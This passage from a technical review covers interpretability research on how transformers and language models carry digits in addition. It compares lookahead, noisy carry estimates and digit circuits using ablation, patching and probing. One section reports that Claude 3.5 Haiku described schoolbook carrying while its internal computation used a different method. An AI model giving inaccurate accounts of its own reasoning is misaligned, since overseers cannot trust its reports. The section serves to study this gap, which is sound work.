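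Probes of Qwen3-4B's last layer support the idea that carries are the main problem. They decoded the last digit of the column sum with 98.6% accuracy and the carry-in with 96.8%. Wen and colleagues then calculated answer digits from the probes' readings. They got 96.0% of the digits right when they replaced the carry reading with the true carry, but only 90.5% when they replaced the column-sum reading with the true one instead.

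The probes do not show that the carry estimate is continuous. Rounding the output of a probe for Φ gave the right carry 92.1% of the time, compared with 96.8% for a probe that read the carry directly. Wen and colleagues got better evidence by pushing the activations in the direction that separates one carry from the next and observing when the digit changed. In the examples they report, cases close to a threshold needed a smaller push than cases far from one, as expected if the estimate is continuous.

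The account does not extend easily to multiplication. When Bolton and colleagues fitted the same formula to Qwen3.5-2B's errors in multiplying two-digit numbers, it fit worse than a flat line (R² = −1.74). Multiplication has larger carries and several partial products to add, so one noisy carry estimate may be too simple a model.

### Comparing the predictions

All three accounts of off-by-one errors predict the close-carry pattern that Bie and colleagues found. For the noisy estimate, the connection is exact, because multiplying Φ by 10 and rounding down gives the column total one place to the right. A total of 9 therefore means Φ is between 0.9 and 1, and a total of 10 means it is between 1 and 1.1. In both ranges, a small error in the estimate is most likely to change the carry.

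For a more direct comparison, the next table uses data from Baeumel and colleagues to show Gemma-2-2B's accuracy at the hundreds digit beside the predictions of two accounts. The predictions in the noise column use σ = 0.05, the value fitted to Qwen3-4B, and are for random digits within each test set.

| Test set | Example | Gemma-2-2B | Lookahead, random choice at 9 | Noisy estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
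| No carry | 231 + 124 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Carry from the units only | 236 + 125 | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| Cascade through the tens | 246 + 155 | 68% | 50% | 69% |
| Direct carry from the tens | 252 + 163 | 99% | 100% | 97% |
| Tens sum to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 75% | 50% | 76% |

The noisy estimate fits this model very well, even though its one adjustable number comes from a different model and task. It fits the other two, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, less well. Both did better on cascades than on sums where the tens digits add up to 9 without a carry, but the formula predicts the reverse. They may tend to carry when the case is uncertain, as Baeumel and colleagues suggest for Gemma-2-9B. An estimate that was slightly too high on average would have the same effect.

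These test sets include few of the sums that would best distinguish between the accounts. A better test would extend the earlier comparison of 246 + 155 with 251 + 150 to the four sums below, or to many others like them.

| Sum | Tens digits sum to | Φ | Independent failures | Lookahead, random choice at 9 | Noisy estimate, σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 246 + 155 = 401 | 9 | 1.01 | p | 50% | 42% |
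| 251 + 150 = 401 | 10 | 1.01 | p | 0% | 42% |
| 256 + 142 = 398 | 9 | 0.98 | p | 50% | 34% |
| 251 + 140 = 391 | 9 | 0.91 | p | 50% | 4% |

If failures are independent, all four sums have the same error rate. If the network uses lookahead, only 251 + 150 is safe from error. If it uses a noisy estimate, only 251 + 140 is fairly safe, because its carry potential is furthest from 1.

Researchers could also reanalyse the errors that Bie and colleagues collected. The classification treats a column total of 10 the same whether the digits sum to 10 or sum to 9 with a carry-in. With random digits, about 53% of close-carry columns have digits that sum to 9. If failures are independent, the same share of close-carry errors should come from those columns. Under strict lookahead, the share should be 100%. Under the noisy estimate, it should be about 73% with σ = 0.05 and 94% with σ = 0.01, because columns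 that sum to 9 tend to have a carry potential closer to the threshold. A very precise estimate would therefore be hard to distinguish from lookahead this way, so researchers would still need the matched sums in the table.

The independent-failure model is compatible with either lookahead or the noisy estimate. It describes how often close carries fail and how the failures combine, while the other two describe what causes the failures. In either case, p would be an average over easier and harder close carries.

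In their strict forms, lookahead and the noisy estimate make different predictions about sums such as 251 + 150, but noise can produce something close to a limited lookahead. For two operands, the next column contributes at most 1.8 to the carry potential, the one after it at most 0.18, and the third at most 0.018. If σ is 0.05, the noise leaves the first contribution clear, partly obscures the second and hides the third. The model would then behave as if its lookahead covered between one and two columns, which roughly matches the results for Mistral and Gemma.

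These two accounts may be easier to tell apart during training. Wen and colleagues examined a partly trained addition network from Quirke and colleagues and found the same peaks in the error rate near whole numbers. A researcher could repeat this analysis at every checkpoint. If the network is refining an estimate, the peaks should narrow gradually. If it is learning to look ahead one more column at a time, they should narrow in steps, with errors confined first to values of Φ within 0.1 of a whole number, then to those within 0.01.

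## Checking an inferred algorithm against the network's internals

Matched sums such as 246 + 155 and 251 + 150 can rule out some procedures, but an explanation based on a network's errors is still a guess about what happens inside it. Researchers have tested several such explanations of how networks add by examining or changing the networks' activations. Some held up, some needed revision, and some were wrong.

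### Ablation, patching and probing

In ablation, a researcher disables part of a network and measures what gets worse. The researcher might replace an attention head's output with zeros (zero ablation) or with its average over many sums (mean ablation). Mean ablation is gentler because it removes the information about a particular sum but keeps the values in their usual range. If ablating the head causes errors only in digits that receive a carry, the network needs that head for carrying. But ablation can miss an important part if other parts compensate for its loss. It can also make a part seem more important than it is, because unusual values may disrupt later calculations.

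Patching copies activations from one sum into the calculation of another. In 347 + 285 = 632 the units column carries, and in 347 + 281 = 628 it doesn't. A researcher could run the first sum with an activation copied from the second. If that activation holds only the carry from the units, the answer should change from 632 to 622. If it also holds the units digit, the answer should change to 628. A successful patch shows that the activation can control the answer. But as *Weight Patching* (2026) points out, the part of the network that produced the activation might only be passing on a result calculated elsewhere.

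A probe shows whether a quantity such as a carry is present in the activations, but not whether the network uses it. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, probes read carries about equally well at two stages in the training of Olmo-3-7B, a language model. The study also tried to control the carries by transferring activations between paired sums, using 64 pairs with opposite carries into one column. Swapping a part of the activations chosen by a learning algorithm produced the predicted answer in only 1.6% of cases at the earlier stage and 12.5% at the later one. Copying whole activations at selected positions never produced it. The interventions may have targeted the wrong places, so the model might still use the carries that the probes found.

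A swap can also succeed without revealing how the network adds. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a program to find a direction in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B that behaved like a carry. Swapping its value between two-digit sums changed the tens digit as a carry should. But the program had combined two directions, one that distinguished sums with a carry from sums without one, and another that moved the answer up or down by 10. When the researchers removed both, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. They could also link the same carry signal to changes of amounts other than 10, which a real carry into the tens could not produce. Researchers who find a direction by searching for successful swaps should therefore also ablate it, to check whether removing it hurts the network's accuracy.

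### Guesses that held up

Quirke and Barez saw from the per-digit loss curves of their one-layer network that each digit improved at its own pace, so they guessed that the network calculates the digits in separate streams. To test this, they disabled the network's calculations at one text position at a time and recorded which digits of the answer went wrong. Disabling the calculations at the equals sign mostly spoiled the first digit of the answer, disabling those at the next position mostly spoiled the second, and so on. At every position, the most common pattern of errors was more than six times as frequent as the next most common.

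This result supports the guess less than it might seem to, because a one-layer architecture makes this behavior almost unavoidable. The attention heads read only the embeddings of earlier tokens, so a value calculated at one position can reach another only through the digits the network outputs.

Testing individual heads is more informative because the network's design doesn't fix the outcome. On sums without carries, mean-ablating either of two heads raised the loss only from 0.05 to 0.08, while ablating the third raised it to 3.7. (An appendix gives losses of 0.016, 0.062 and 4.712 after ablation, which lead to the same conclusion.) Guessing evenly among the ten digits would give a loss of 2.3, so the network did worse than guessing without the third head, because it gave high probabilities to wrong digits. Quirke and Barez conclude that this head adds the two digits in a column.

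From the attention patterns, they infer that the other two heads supply information about the next two columns to the right. Their proposed algorithm for a middle digit has four parts:

1. One head gives the last digit of the column's own sum, which has ten possible values.
2. Another determines whether the next column to the right sums to 8 or less, exactly 9, or 10 or more.
3. The third determines whether the column after that produces a carry.
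4. The feed-forward block looks up the answer digit for each of the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations.

Quirke and Barez write that they have not proved the fourth part experimentally, and argue only that the block is large enough to store the 60 combinations. Disabling the whole block would not prove it, since the network might depend on the block for some other reason. A better test would patch the three heads separately, so that each supplies its information from a different sum, and check whether the network outputs the predicted digit for all 60 combinations.

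The algorithm looks only two columns to the right, so it fails when a carry has to pass through two or more columns, even if the details of the fourth part are wrong. For 445 + 555, it gives 0000 instead of 1000, because the thousands digit depends on the units column, three places away. Quirke and Barez predicted this kind of failure from their analysis and then found high loss on such sums. The error rate of the later one-layer network, described earlier, also fits this prediction. Checking whether the network writes 0000 would be a stricter test, because many other faults could produce high loss on long cascades.

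Kruthoff's two-layer networks provide evidence that adding columns and carrying are separate steps. These networks produce all three answer digits at the same time, so writing order plays no part. Disabling the final feed-forward block makes them leave out most carries, as described earlier. Disabling one attention head in the second layer often makes them carry when they shouldn't. The networks still got every digit right in sums with carries into both the tens and the hundreds. But in sums without carries, only 52% of the hundreds digits and 31% of the tens digits were right, and the rest were one too high. These figures are averages over six networks, which varied widely. The head therefore seems to provide information about where not to carry, while the final block seems to add the carry to the digit.

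Kruthoff also tracked this division during training by disabling the final block after each epoch, or pass through the training data, and comparing the resulting errors with those of a network that never carries. The two error patterns began to resemble each other at about the same time as a visible bend in the test loss, and their correlation eventually reached 0.98. This links the bend to a change inside the network, which one could not infer from the loss curve alone.

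The networks learned sums below 1,000, in which a carry can pass through at most one column, so studying them shows little about long cascades. Similar networks that could take longer numbers but were trained only on three-digit sums got 10% to 15% of six-digit sums right. Adding 100 six-digit sums to the training data raised accuracy to nearly 100%, and Kruthoff found the same division of labour in that network.

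### Carry heads in language models

The mistakes of some language models suggest that they look about one column ahead for a carry. In *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of Mistral-7B that do this. They patched the information that individual attention heads pass on and measured the effect on the first digit of the answer. When the carry was made in the next column, patching a single head could change that digit's probability by about 50 percentage points. When the carry had to pass through one column first, as in 246 + 155, the largest effect was about 2 points.

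They then disabled the two most influential heads in each of three models. The table shows how this affected accuracy on sums with a carry from the next column. As a control, they also disabled randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

| Model | Before ablation | Two carry heads disabled | Random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 99.2% | 34.8% | 97.0% |
| Llama2-7B | 91.2% | 17.5% | 88.9% |
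| Gemma-7B | 99.3% | 1.5% | 96.8% |

Most of the changed answers matched the result of adding the columns without the carry. The models therefore need these heads for carries from the next column, but not for adding the digits in a column. This supports the main idea behind one-column lookahead. Models may still use more distant columns despite the small effect at two columns, because many heads might each supply a little of that information.

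Wang and colleagues also used the heads to improve Mistral-7B's addition without further training. While the model wrote each answer, a program checked the operands for carries. If no carry was due, it blocked the heads' attention to the next column, and if one was due, it increased their attention to the column where the carry began. Accuracy on 20-digit sums rose from 2% to 38%. Because the program supplied information the model had trouble working out, the improvement shows that the heads can deliver a carry, but not that the model already had the right carries internally. Many of the remaining errors came from misaligned operands, which this intervention could not correct.

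Fine-tuning produced a different procedure. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B on many sums with long chains of columns that sum to 9. Half of the sums had a carry at the end of the chain. One attention head then began to attend directly to the column where the carry started, however far away it was. This resembles the second procedure from the beginning of the report, which finds the nearest column to the right that does not sum to 9. Another head seems to help the first one find that column. In a model trained on chains of up to ten columns, disabling either head reduced accuracy on four-column chains from 99.7% to between 51% and 56%, which is about chance level. Accuracy on carries from the next column or the one after it stayed at 100%.

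The model still used its original method for short carries and had learned a new one for long carries. So a question that assumes a network has only one algorithm may have no correct answer.

### Shared carries in deeper networks

Work on deeper networks showed that Quirke and Barez's account of separate streams needed revision. In *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2025) trained fifteen two-layer networks on addition with 5 to 15 digits, and most of the networks got at least 99.999% of sums right. These networks write the highest digit first, so they must have followed any cascade of carries through all the columns by the time they reach the equals sign.

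The researchers considered three explanations of how the five-digit network does this:

- **More accurate cascades.** The network uses the same subtasks as the one-layer network but has extra calculations for carries through columns that sum to 9. They abandoned this idea because the network seemed to have too few active parts before the first answer digit.
- **Full column sums.** The network stores each column's sum as a number from 0 to 18 and combines these numbers to work out the whole answer by the equals sign. They abandoned this after experiments showed that the network still added individual columns while it was writing the answer.
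- **Three kinds of column.** The network records only whether each column will not carry, might carry or will certainly carry. It combines these records from the lowest columns upward to settle the uncertain cases, then adds each column's digits when it needs them.

All three methods give the right answer to every sum, so testing the finished network's answers could not have distinguished them. Quirke and colleagues say the second method appealed to them because it resembled good human-written code. The method that seems simplest to a researcher may not be the one the network learns.

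Several kinds of evidence support the third explanation. The researchers applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most, to the outputs of individual heads. Several heads' outputs formed three groups that matched the three kinds of column. Patching results also agreed with the proposed role of every head tested. It remains uncertain whether the outputs of two heads form two groups or three, but small changes to the algorithm would make it work in either case.

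In this network, the streams are no longer independent. Disabling one head at the last digit of the second operand affected the top four digits of the answer but not the tens or units. The head helps calculate a carry that affects several higher digits. Extra layers allow this sharing because later positions can read results from earlier ones. Separate learning curves for each digit therefore do not imply that the network computes the digits with separate components.

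The network needs the carry from the tens column to calculate the hundreds digit, and it has already worked out this carry before writing the answer. Yet patching suggests that it works the carry out again from the tens digits alone, and uses the earlier result only when the two disagree. Quirke and colleagues suggest that it first learned the simple method, which is right about 90% of the time, and later learned the correction. Training curves for each kind of sum could test this, since the hundreds error should fall first on sums with a direct carry from the tens and later on cascades.

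Quirke and colleagues report that all fifteen networks use the same core algorithm, based on a search of each network for the parts that the algorithm requires. This is weaker evidence than a full analysis of each network, because a network could contain the same parts but combine them differently. Still, finding the parts in all fifteen makes it less likely that the first result was peculiar to one network.

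### Digit circuits or a bag of heuristics?

Three studies of Llama 3 8B use different kinds of evidence and reach partly different conclusions. Levy and Geva found that the model's wrong sums often had only one wrong digit, which suggests that it handles the digits separately. This is surprising because the model reads and writes every number up to 999 as a single token.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, tested the idea by patching. Using sums without carries, they identified neurons whose activity depended on the digits at one place, such as the 7 and 1 in the units place of 347 + 231. They then copied these neurons' activity from a second sum, such as 261 + 512 = 773, into the model's run on 347 + 231. If the neurons control only the units digit, the model should answer 573 instead of 578.

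The next table shows how often the model's answer changed in exactly this way when the two sums shared their first operand.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

If the digits changed at random, the answer would rarely change in one particular digit and stay the same in the other two, so these results are good evidence that the model can control digit places separately. They don't show that the places are fully independent, since many patches failed. The table also reports each test at the selection threshold that worked best, so the success rates are probably somewhat too high.

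To test whether these neurons also control carries, Baeumel and colleagues patched the activations of the units neurons from a sum with a carry into a sum without one. For example, patching from 347 + 415 = 762 into 347 + 231 = 578 should change the answer to 572 if only the units digit transfers, and to 582 if the carry transfers too. Patching raised the probability of answers like 572 much more than that of answers like 582. The researchers conclude that the model probably handles carries elsewhere. However, they selected the neurons using sums without carries, so they could easily have missed neurons that matter mainly for carrying.

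Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined the same model and found what they call a "bag of heuristics". They used patching to find the parts that matter for arithmetic, then replaced the activity of everything else with its average. The remaining parts preserved 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score it gave the correct answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each important feed-forward layer were enough to do the calculations.

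Many of these neurons follow simple rules. For 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron raises the scores of answers between 150 and 180. Others respond when an operand lies in a certain range or when the answer has a certain remainder. Suppose one rule raises the scores of answers from 150 to 165, another raises the scores of even numbers, and a third raises the scores of numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only 158 fits all three. A computer program matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule of this kind.

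The two accounts may be compatible, because the simple rules could be small parts of a digit-by-digit method. In this example, the last two rules together determine the units digit, while the first mainly determines the higher digits. Baeumel and colleagues examined some of the neurons they had identified and found that a neuron's rule often matched its digit group. A neuron that responded to even answers belonged to the units group, and one that responded to answers from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group.

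The studies still differ on how much of the network matters. For addition in Llama 3 8B, Baeumel and colleagues' digit groups include an average of about 60% of the neurons in each layer they studied, while Nikankin and colleagues needed only 1.5%. This is probably because they used different criteria. Baeumel and colleagues selected neurons whose activity changes with the digits, and many of those neurons may have little effect on the answer.

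To see how such rules develop, Nikankin and colleagues examined training checkpoints of another language model, Pythia-6.9B. The rules already explained most of the model's arithmetic early in training, and the collection gradually approached its final form. A slow decline in error at one digit place might therefore mean that the network is gradually adding and improving many narrow rules, with no single moment when it learns to add.

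### An explanation that did not match the calculation

Sometimes the guess about a model's algorithm comes from the model's own explanation. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku describes the schoolbook method of adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the model's internal calculation and instead found one path that estimates the size of the answer and a parallel path that works out its last digit. One component they describe acts like an entry in an addition table, responding when the operands end in 6 and 9 and favouring answers that end in 5.

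Combining the two paths gives the answer without a separate carrying step. If the estimate is 92 and the last digit is 5, the answer is 95, the nearest number ending in 5. Anthropic, which develops Claude, suggests in its summary of the study that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations but had to develop its own way of calculating answers directly. The model's explanation therefore gives the method people teach, which may not be the one it used.

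Analyzing wrong answers could lead to the same mistake. Suppose a model with these two paths estimates 36 + 59 as 89. The nearest number ending in 5 is 85, so the model answers 85 instead of 95, and its tens digit is off by one. Forgetting the carry would also give 85, so someone who saw only this answer would reasonably conclude that the model uses carries and missed one.

The pattern of errors over many sums could distinguish the two causes. A missed carry can make the answer 10 too low only when the units digits sum to 10 or more, and an unnecessary carry can make it 10 too high only when they sum to 9 or less. If the model combines an estimate with the last digit, either error could occur in either kind of sum. For example, in 31 + 54 = 85, an estimate of 79 would lead to an answer of 75, the nearest number ending in 5, even though the units digits sum to only 5. If the estimate's error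 were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.5, about 4.6% of answers would be off by 10, whether or not the sum needed a carry.

A model's written steps can be better evidence of its algorithm when it writes them before the answer, because it can then use them in its calculation. An explanation written after the answer, like the one from Claude 3.5 Haiku, cannot have affected that answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* tested whether Olmo-3-7B uses its written steps by blocking its attention to selected parts of them. In the final version of the model, blocking statements about carries changed later predictions more than blocking randomly chosen parts.

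### Two explanations for the same off-by-one error

Researchers may not know why a network makes an error even when they can see inside it. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained six-layer transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers. The best of three networks trained with a space between every pair of digits got 89% of products completely right, while the only network trained without spaces got 1%. The researchers suggest that the spaces help because each one gives the network a separate position to prepare the next digit.

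At these positions, the network's activations form a ring, and the place on the ring corresponds to the size of the carry. In multiplication a carry can be much larger than 1, and in these data it reached 30. The researchers tested whether the network uses this information by patching pairs of problems with different carries into the thousands. They chose pairs whose column sums at that place were as close as possible, and these sums matched exactly in at least 90% of cases. (In multiplication, a column sum is the total of the digit products that belong to a place, before any carry.)

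In one test, the carry into the thousands was 10 in the first problem and 5 in the second. The researchers copied the activation at the space before the thousands digit from the second problem into the first. The network then wrote the digit implied by a carry of 5 in 46% of cases when the copy was made after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. The researchers do not count copies made after the last layer as evidence, because the activation there already determines the answer.

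Matching the pairs was essential. In a similar test on the ten-thousands digit, copying activations from matched problems produced the expected digit in 85% to 95% of cases, while copying the average activation of all problems with the other carry produced it only about 10% of the time. But matching also limits the conclusion, because when the column sums are equal, a successful patch could be moving either the carry or the total of the column sum and the carry. Satariyan and colleagues propose a further test in which the last digits of the column sums differ.

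The network's remaining errors were mostly in the thousands and ten-thousands digits, and almost all were off by one. A carry that is one too high or too low would cause this. The network also arranges the digits 0 to 9 in order around a circle, with 9 next to 0, so a small error in the angle would turn a digit into one of its neighbours even if the carry was right. Language models may be open to the same kind of error. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three of them represent numbers along a helix, a spiral that combines circular patterns with a steady increase.

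Errors between 9 and 0 could help separate the two causes. Suppose the thousands digit should be 9 but the network writes 0. If the carry into the thousands was one too high, the column total reached the next multiple of 10, so the carry into the ten-thousands should also be one too high. The ten-thousands digit would then tend to be wrong too, provided the network uses the same carry into the thousands to compute both digits. If only the angle of the thousands digit was wrong, the ten-thousands digit should usually be right.

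For a more direct test, a researcher could train a probe to read the carry from the ring, using problems that the network gets right, and then apply the probe to problems it gets wrong. If the carry the probe reads is off by one in the same direction as the digit, the error probably arose in the carry. If the probe reads the correct carry, the error probably arose later, when the network turned the column total into a digit.

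## What outputs alone can and cannot establish

Quirke and colleagues had to look inside their deeper networks to choose between three explanations of how they handle carries, because all three gave the right answer to every sum. Outputs have limits of this kind even while a network still makes mistakes. Learning curves are especially easy to over-interpret, because they can seem to answer three different questions:

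- **Learning order:** at which digit places did the errors fall first during training?
- **Computing order:** when the trained network adds two numbers, which digits and carries does it work out first?
- **Algorithm:** what steps take it from the operands to the answer?

Per-digit curves measure only the order in which a network learns the digits, not the order in which it computes them. Suppose a researcher trains four separate networks on the same sums, one for each digit of the answer, and runs them side by side. If the thousands network learns fastest and the units network slowest, the curves will fall from the highest place to the lowest, which is the order Zhao and colleagues found. Yet the networks produce all four digits at the same time, so the digits have no computing order. The researcher could probably reverse the learning order by changing the four learning rates, without changing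 how each finished network works out its digit.

The order in which a network computes the digits doesn't determine its algorithm either. A network could work from the units digit leftward by passing each carry along, or by searching to the right of each column for the nearest column whose digits don't sum to 9. The search would be the same algorithm if it took the columns in any other order.

The format of the training data fixes the order in which a network writes the digits, and this can differ from the order in which it learns them. In reverse format, the networks of Zhao and colleagues wrote the units digit first but learned it last. Neither order shows when a trained network computes a carry.

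### Names for skills, and networks without errors

The researcher also chooses which skills a learning curve measures. Zhao and colleagues define each subskill as predicting one digit of the answer, and they describe their analysis as intentionally black-box, so it does not reveal the circuits behind these skills. Other definitions would give equally clear curves. For example, the units digit of a sum is determined by whether the sum is odd or even and by its remainder after division by 5. A researcher could plot an error curve for each, with guessing giving error rates of 50% and 80%. Both errors would reach zero by the time the units error did, because a correct units digit makes both right. This would happen even if the network never separately computed whether the sum was odd or even.

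The same caution applies to a "carry skill". A falling error on sums with a carry shows that the network gets more of those sums right. But the schoolbook method defines that category, and the network may not use that method.

Once a network gets every test sum right, there are no mistakes left to interpret, but its answers can still rule out incomplete procedures. In 444 + 555 = 0999 and 445 + 555 = 1000, the numbers being added have the same hundreds and tens digits. Any procedure that ignores the units digits must treat the two sums alike, and will tend to get the thousands digit wrong in one of them. If a network gets many new pairs like this right, its thousands digit must depend on the units digits, though the answers cannot show how the network uses them.

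### When no number of tests is enough

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, turn this limit into a general rule. They ask how many trials an experimenter needs to establish a claim about how a system works, while keeping the probability of asserting a false claim at or below a chosen level, α. The answer depends on what they call the information distance:

D* = max over w of min over θ′ of Σₐ wₐ × KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′))

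θ is the true mechanism, and θ′ ranges over all mechanisms that would make the claim false. Each a is a kind of trial, wₐ is the share of trials the experimenter spends on it, and Pₐ(θ) is the distribution of results it gives under mechanism θ. KL is the measure of difference between distributions that Zhao and colleagues also use. D* is therefore the average evidence per trial against the false alternative that is hardest to exclude, when the experimenter chooses the best mixture of trials.

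If D* is zero, more data does not help. Any rule that respects the limit α will assert the claim at most a share α of the time, even when the claim is true. If D* is above zero, a rule that is sure to establish the claim needs, on average, at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials, where the logarithm is natural. For α = 5%, the numerator is about 3.

Suppose, for example, that a network uses one-column lookahead and chooses at random when the next column sums to 9. A researcher wants to rule out one rival explanation, the noisy carry estimate with σ = 0.05. The table shows how the work required depends on which sums are tested.

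| Sums like | Hundreds error with lookahead | Hundreds error with noisy estimate | Evidence per sum | Minimum number of sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 231 + 124 | 0% | practically 0% | practically 0 | practically unlimited |
| 246 + 155 | 50% | 42% | 0.013 | 231 |
| 251 + 150 | 0% | 42% | 0.54 | 6 |

A network with the noisy estimate gets the hundreds digit right in 58% of sums like 251 + 150, so it would get six such sums in a row right only about 4% of the time (0.58^6).

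Six sums are enough here because lookahead is compared with only one rival. The claim that a network uses lookahead is much stronger, because it requires ruling out every other mechanism, including any that produces the same answers with the same probabilities by different steps. Answers alone cannot distinguish lookahead from such a mechanism, however many sums are tested. Outputs can therefore favour lookahead over a named rival, but they cannot establish that the network uses it.

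He and colleagues construct twins of this kind. One is a network of four noisy units that feed into each other in loops, and the other is a chain without loops. At a particular delay after the input, both produce the same outputs with the same probabilities, so no number of input-output tests at that delay can tell them apart. But the looped network has 0.28 bits of integrated information and the chain has none. Integrated information measures how far a system works as a whole instead of as separate parts, and one theory identifies it with consciousness. Recording a single internal unit is enough to tell the two apart with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units takes about four trials.

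### Perfect networks with different circuits

Trained networks also differ in ways that their accuracy does not show. He et al. trained 30 small recurrent networks to report, after each binary digit, whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. The networks read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry information forward in six hidden units. All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

The researchers then looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carried this information. In two separate runs, a network read three-digit beginnings, such as 110 and 100. The researchers copied the activations of some hidden units from the second run into the first, and the network went on to read the same three further digits. The copy succeeded if the network's answer now matched the second beginning. With eight possible beginnings for each run and eight possible endings, there were 512 cases, and the researchers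 calculated the exact success rate of every set of units.

With a required success rate of 90%, the smallest sufficient set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. In ten networks, the size of this set changed during training while accuracy stayed the same. In one of these, it dropped from four units to three between two checkpoints. A network can therefore keep changing internally while its error curve stays at zero.

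This doesn't prove that the networks use different algorithms. They could all update a record of odd or even in the same way but store it in different numbers of units. Small differences in success rate can also produce different counts, because a set passes the test at 90.1% but fails at 89.9%.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition provides better evidence of different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 59 and found two main procedures. Both are easier to picture on a 12-hour clock.

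In the Clock algorithm, the network represents each number as an angle and adds the angles. For 10 + 3, it adds 300° and 90° to get 390°, which is one full turn plus 30°, or 1 o'clock. In the Pizza algorithm, the network takes the midpoint between the positions of the two numbers. The midpoint for 10 and 3 lies on a line through the centre of the clock. The midpoints for 11 and 2 and for 12 and 1 lie on the same line, because these pairs also add up to 1 o'clock. Each answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by finding the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

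The Pizza algorithm, unlike the Clock algorithm, has trouble adding numbers that are opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite, so their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so the algorithm can't distinguish the two pairs, even though the correct answers are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers on the circle, no two are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite are still hard.

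A trained network can mask this weakness by running several copies of the procedure in parallel, each with the numbers in a different order around its circle. A pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, and it failed completely for certain differences between the two numbers. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%. The Clock network they compared it with was 100% accurate with three circles, and reducing it to one did not produce failures that depended on the difference between the numbers. Damaging a network can therefore reveal characteristic mistakes that the intact network does not make.

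The intact networks can also be told apart from their outputs, if the researcher looks at the scores they give each possible answer. For one circle, the score for the correct answer is the same for every pair in the Clock algorithm. In the Pizza algorithm it is proportional to

|cos(π × k × (a − b) / 59)|

where a and b are the two numbers and k is a whole number that sets their spacing on the circle. The score is therefore lower for nearly opposite pairs, even when the answer is right. Zhong and colleagues summarise this with a measure called distance irrelevance, which runs from 0 to 1 and is low when the score depends strongly on the difference between the numbers. It was 0.17 for their example of a Pizza network and 0.85 for their Clock network.

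The same idea could extend digit-wise analysis to addition networks that no longer make mistakes. If such a network relies on a noisy carry estimate, it should give the correct hundreds digit a lower probability in 251 + 150 than in 251 + 140. One-column lookahead predicts the reverse, because the tens digits sum to 9 only in 251 + 140.

Even with scores, outputs alone cannot establish which algorithm a network uses, since a third procedure could produce the same pattern. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that used neither Clock nor Pizza. Which of the two a network used depended on its width and attention strength, and could change sharply as these settings changed. A researcher who has identified the algorithm in one network therefore cannot assume that a slightly different network, trained on the same sums, uses it too.

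### Comparing errors sum by sum

When a network does make mistakes, the particular sums it gets wrong are more informative than its error rate. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure whether two systems tend to fail on the same inputs. If the systems have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, both will be right or both wrong on a share

e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

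of the inputs. If the actual share is o, the error consistency is

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e)

It is 0 when the systems agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they fail on exactly the same inputs.

Strict one-column lookahead and a procedure that randomly drops one in eleven carries into the hundreds have the same average error at the hundreds place, but error consistency, which corrects for chance agreement, distinguishes them. They are both right or both wrong at that place on 91.8% of random two-operand sums, only slightly more than the 91.4% expected by chance. Their error consistency is therefore only about 0.05, whereas two networks that both used strict lookahead would score 1.

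Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to image recognition, using pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Pairs of people had an average error consistency of 0.331. ResNet-50, a standard network, scored 0.068 with people, and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the visual system of primates, scored 0.066. The two networks scored 0.711 with each other, so CORnet-S made much the same mistakes as the standard network despite its design. Its accuracy alone would not have shown this.

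The researchers treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for two systems to share a strategy. Their example is Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting programs that always produce the same sorted list by different steps. The measure also works only for systems that are neither perfect nor guessing.

Networks that use the same procedure can still make different errors. Two copies of the procedure that drops carries at random would drop different carries, so their error consistency would also be about 0.05. A low score is good evidence of different procedures only when the errors are systematic. Researchers can check whether they are by training two networks with the same design and different random seeds. If the errors of these two hardly agree, low agreement with a third network is only weak evidence that it uses a different procedure.

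### Diagnosing children's arithmetic

Error consistency records only whether each answer is right. Wrong digits contain more information, and education researchers were already using them in the 1970s to work out how children did arithmetic. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, describe a pupil who gave these answers, among others:

- 41 + 9 = 50
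- 328 + 917 = 1345
- 989 + 52 = 1141

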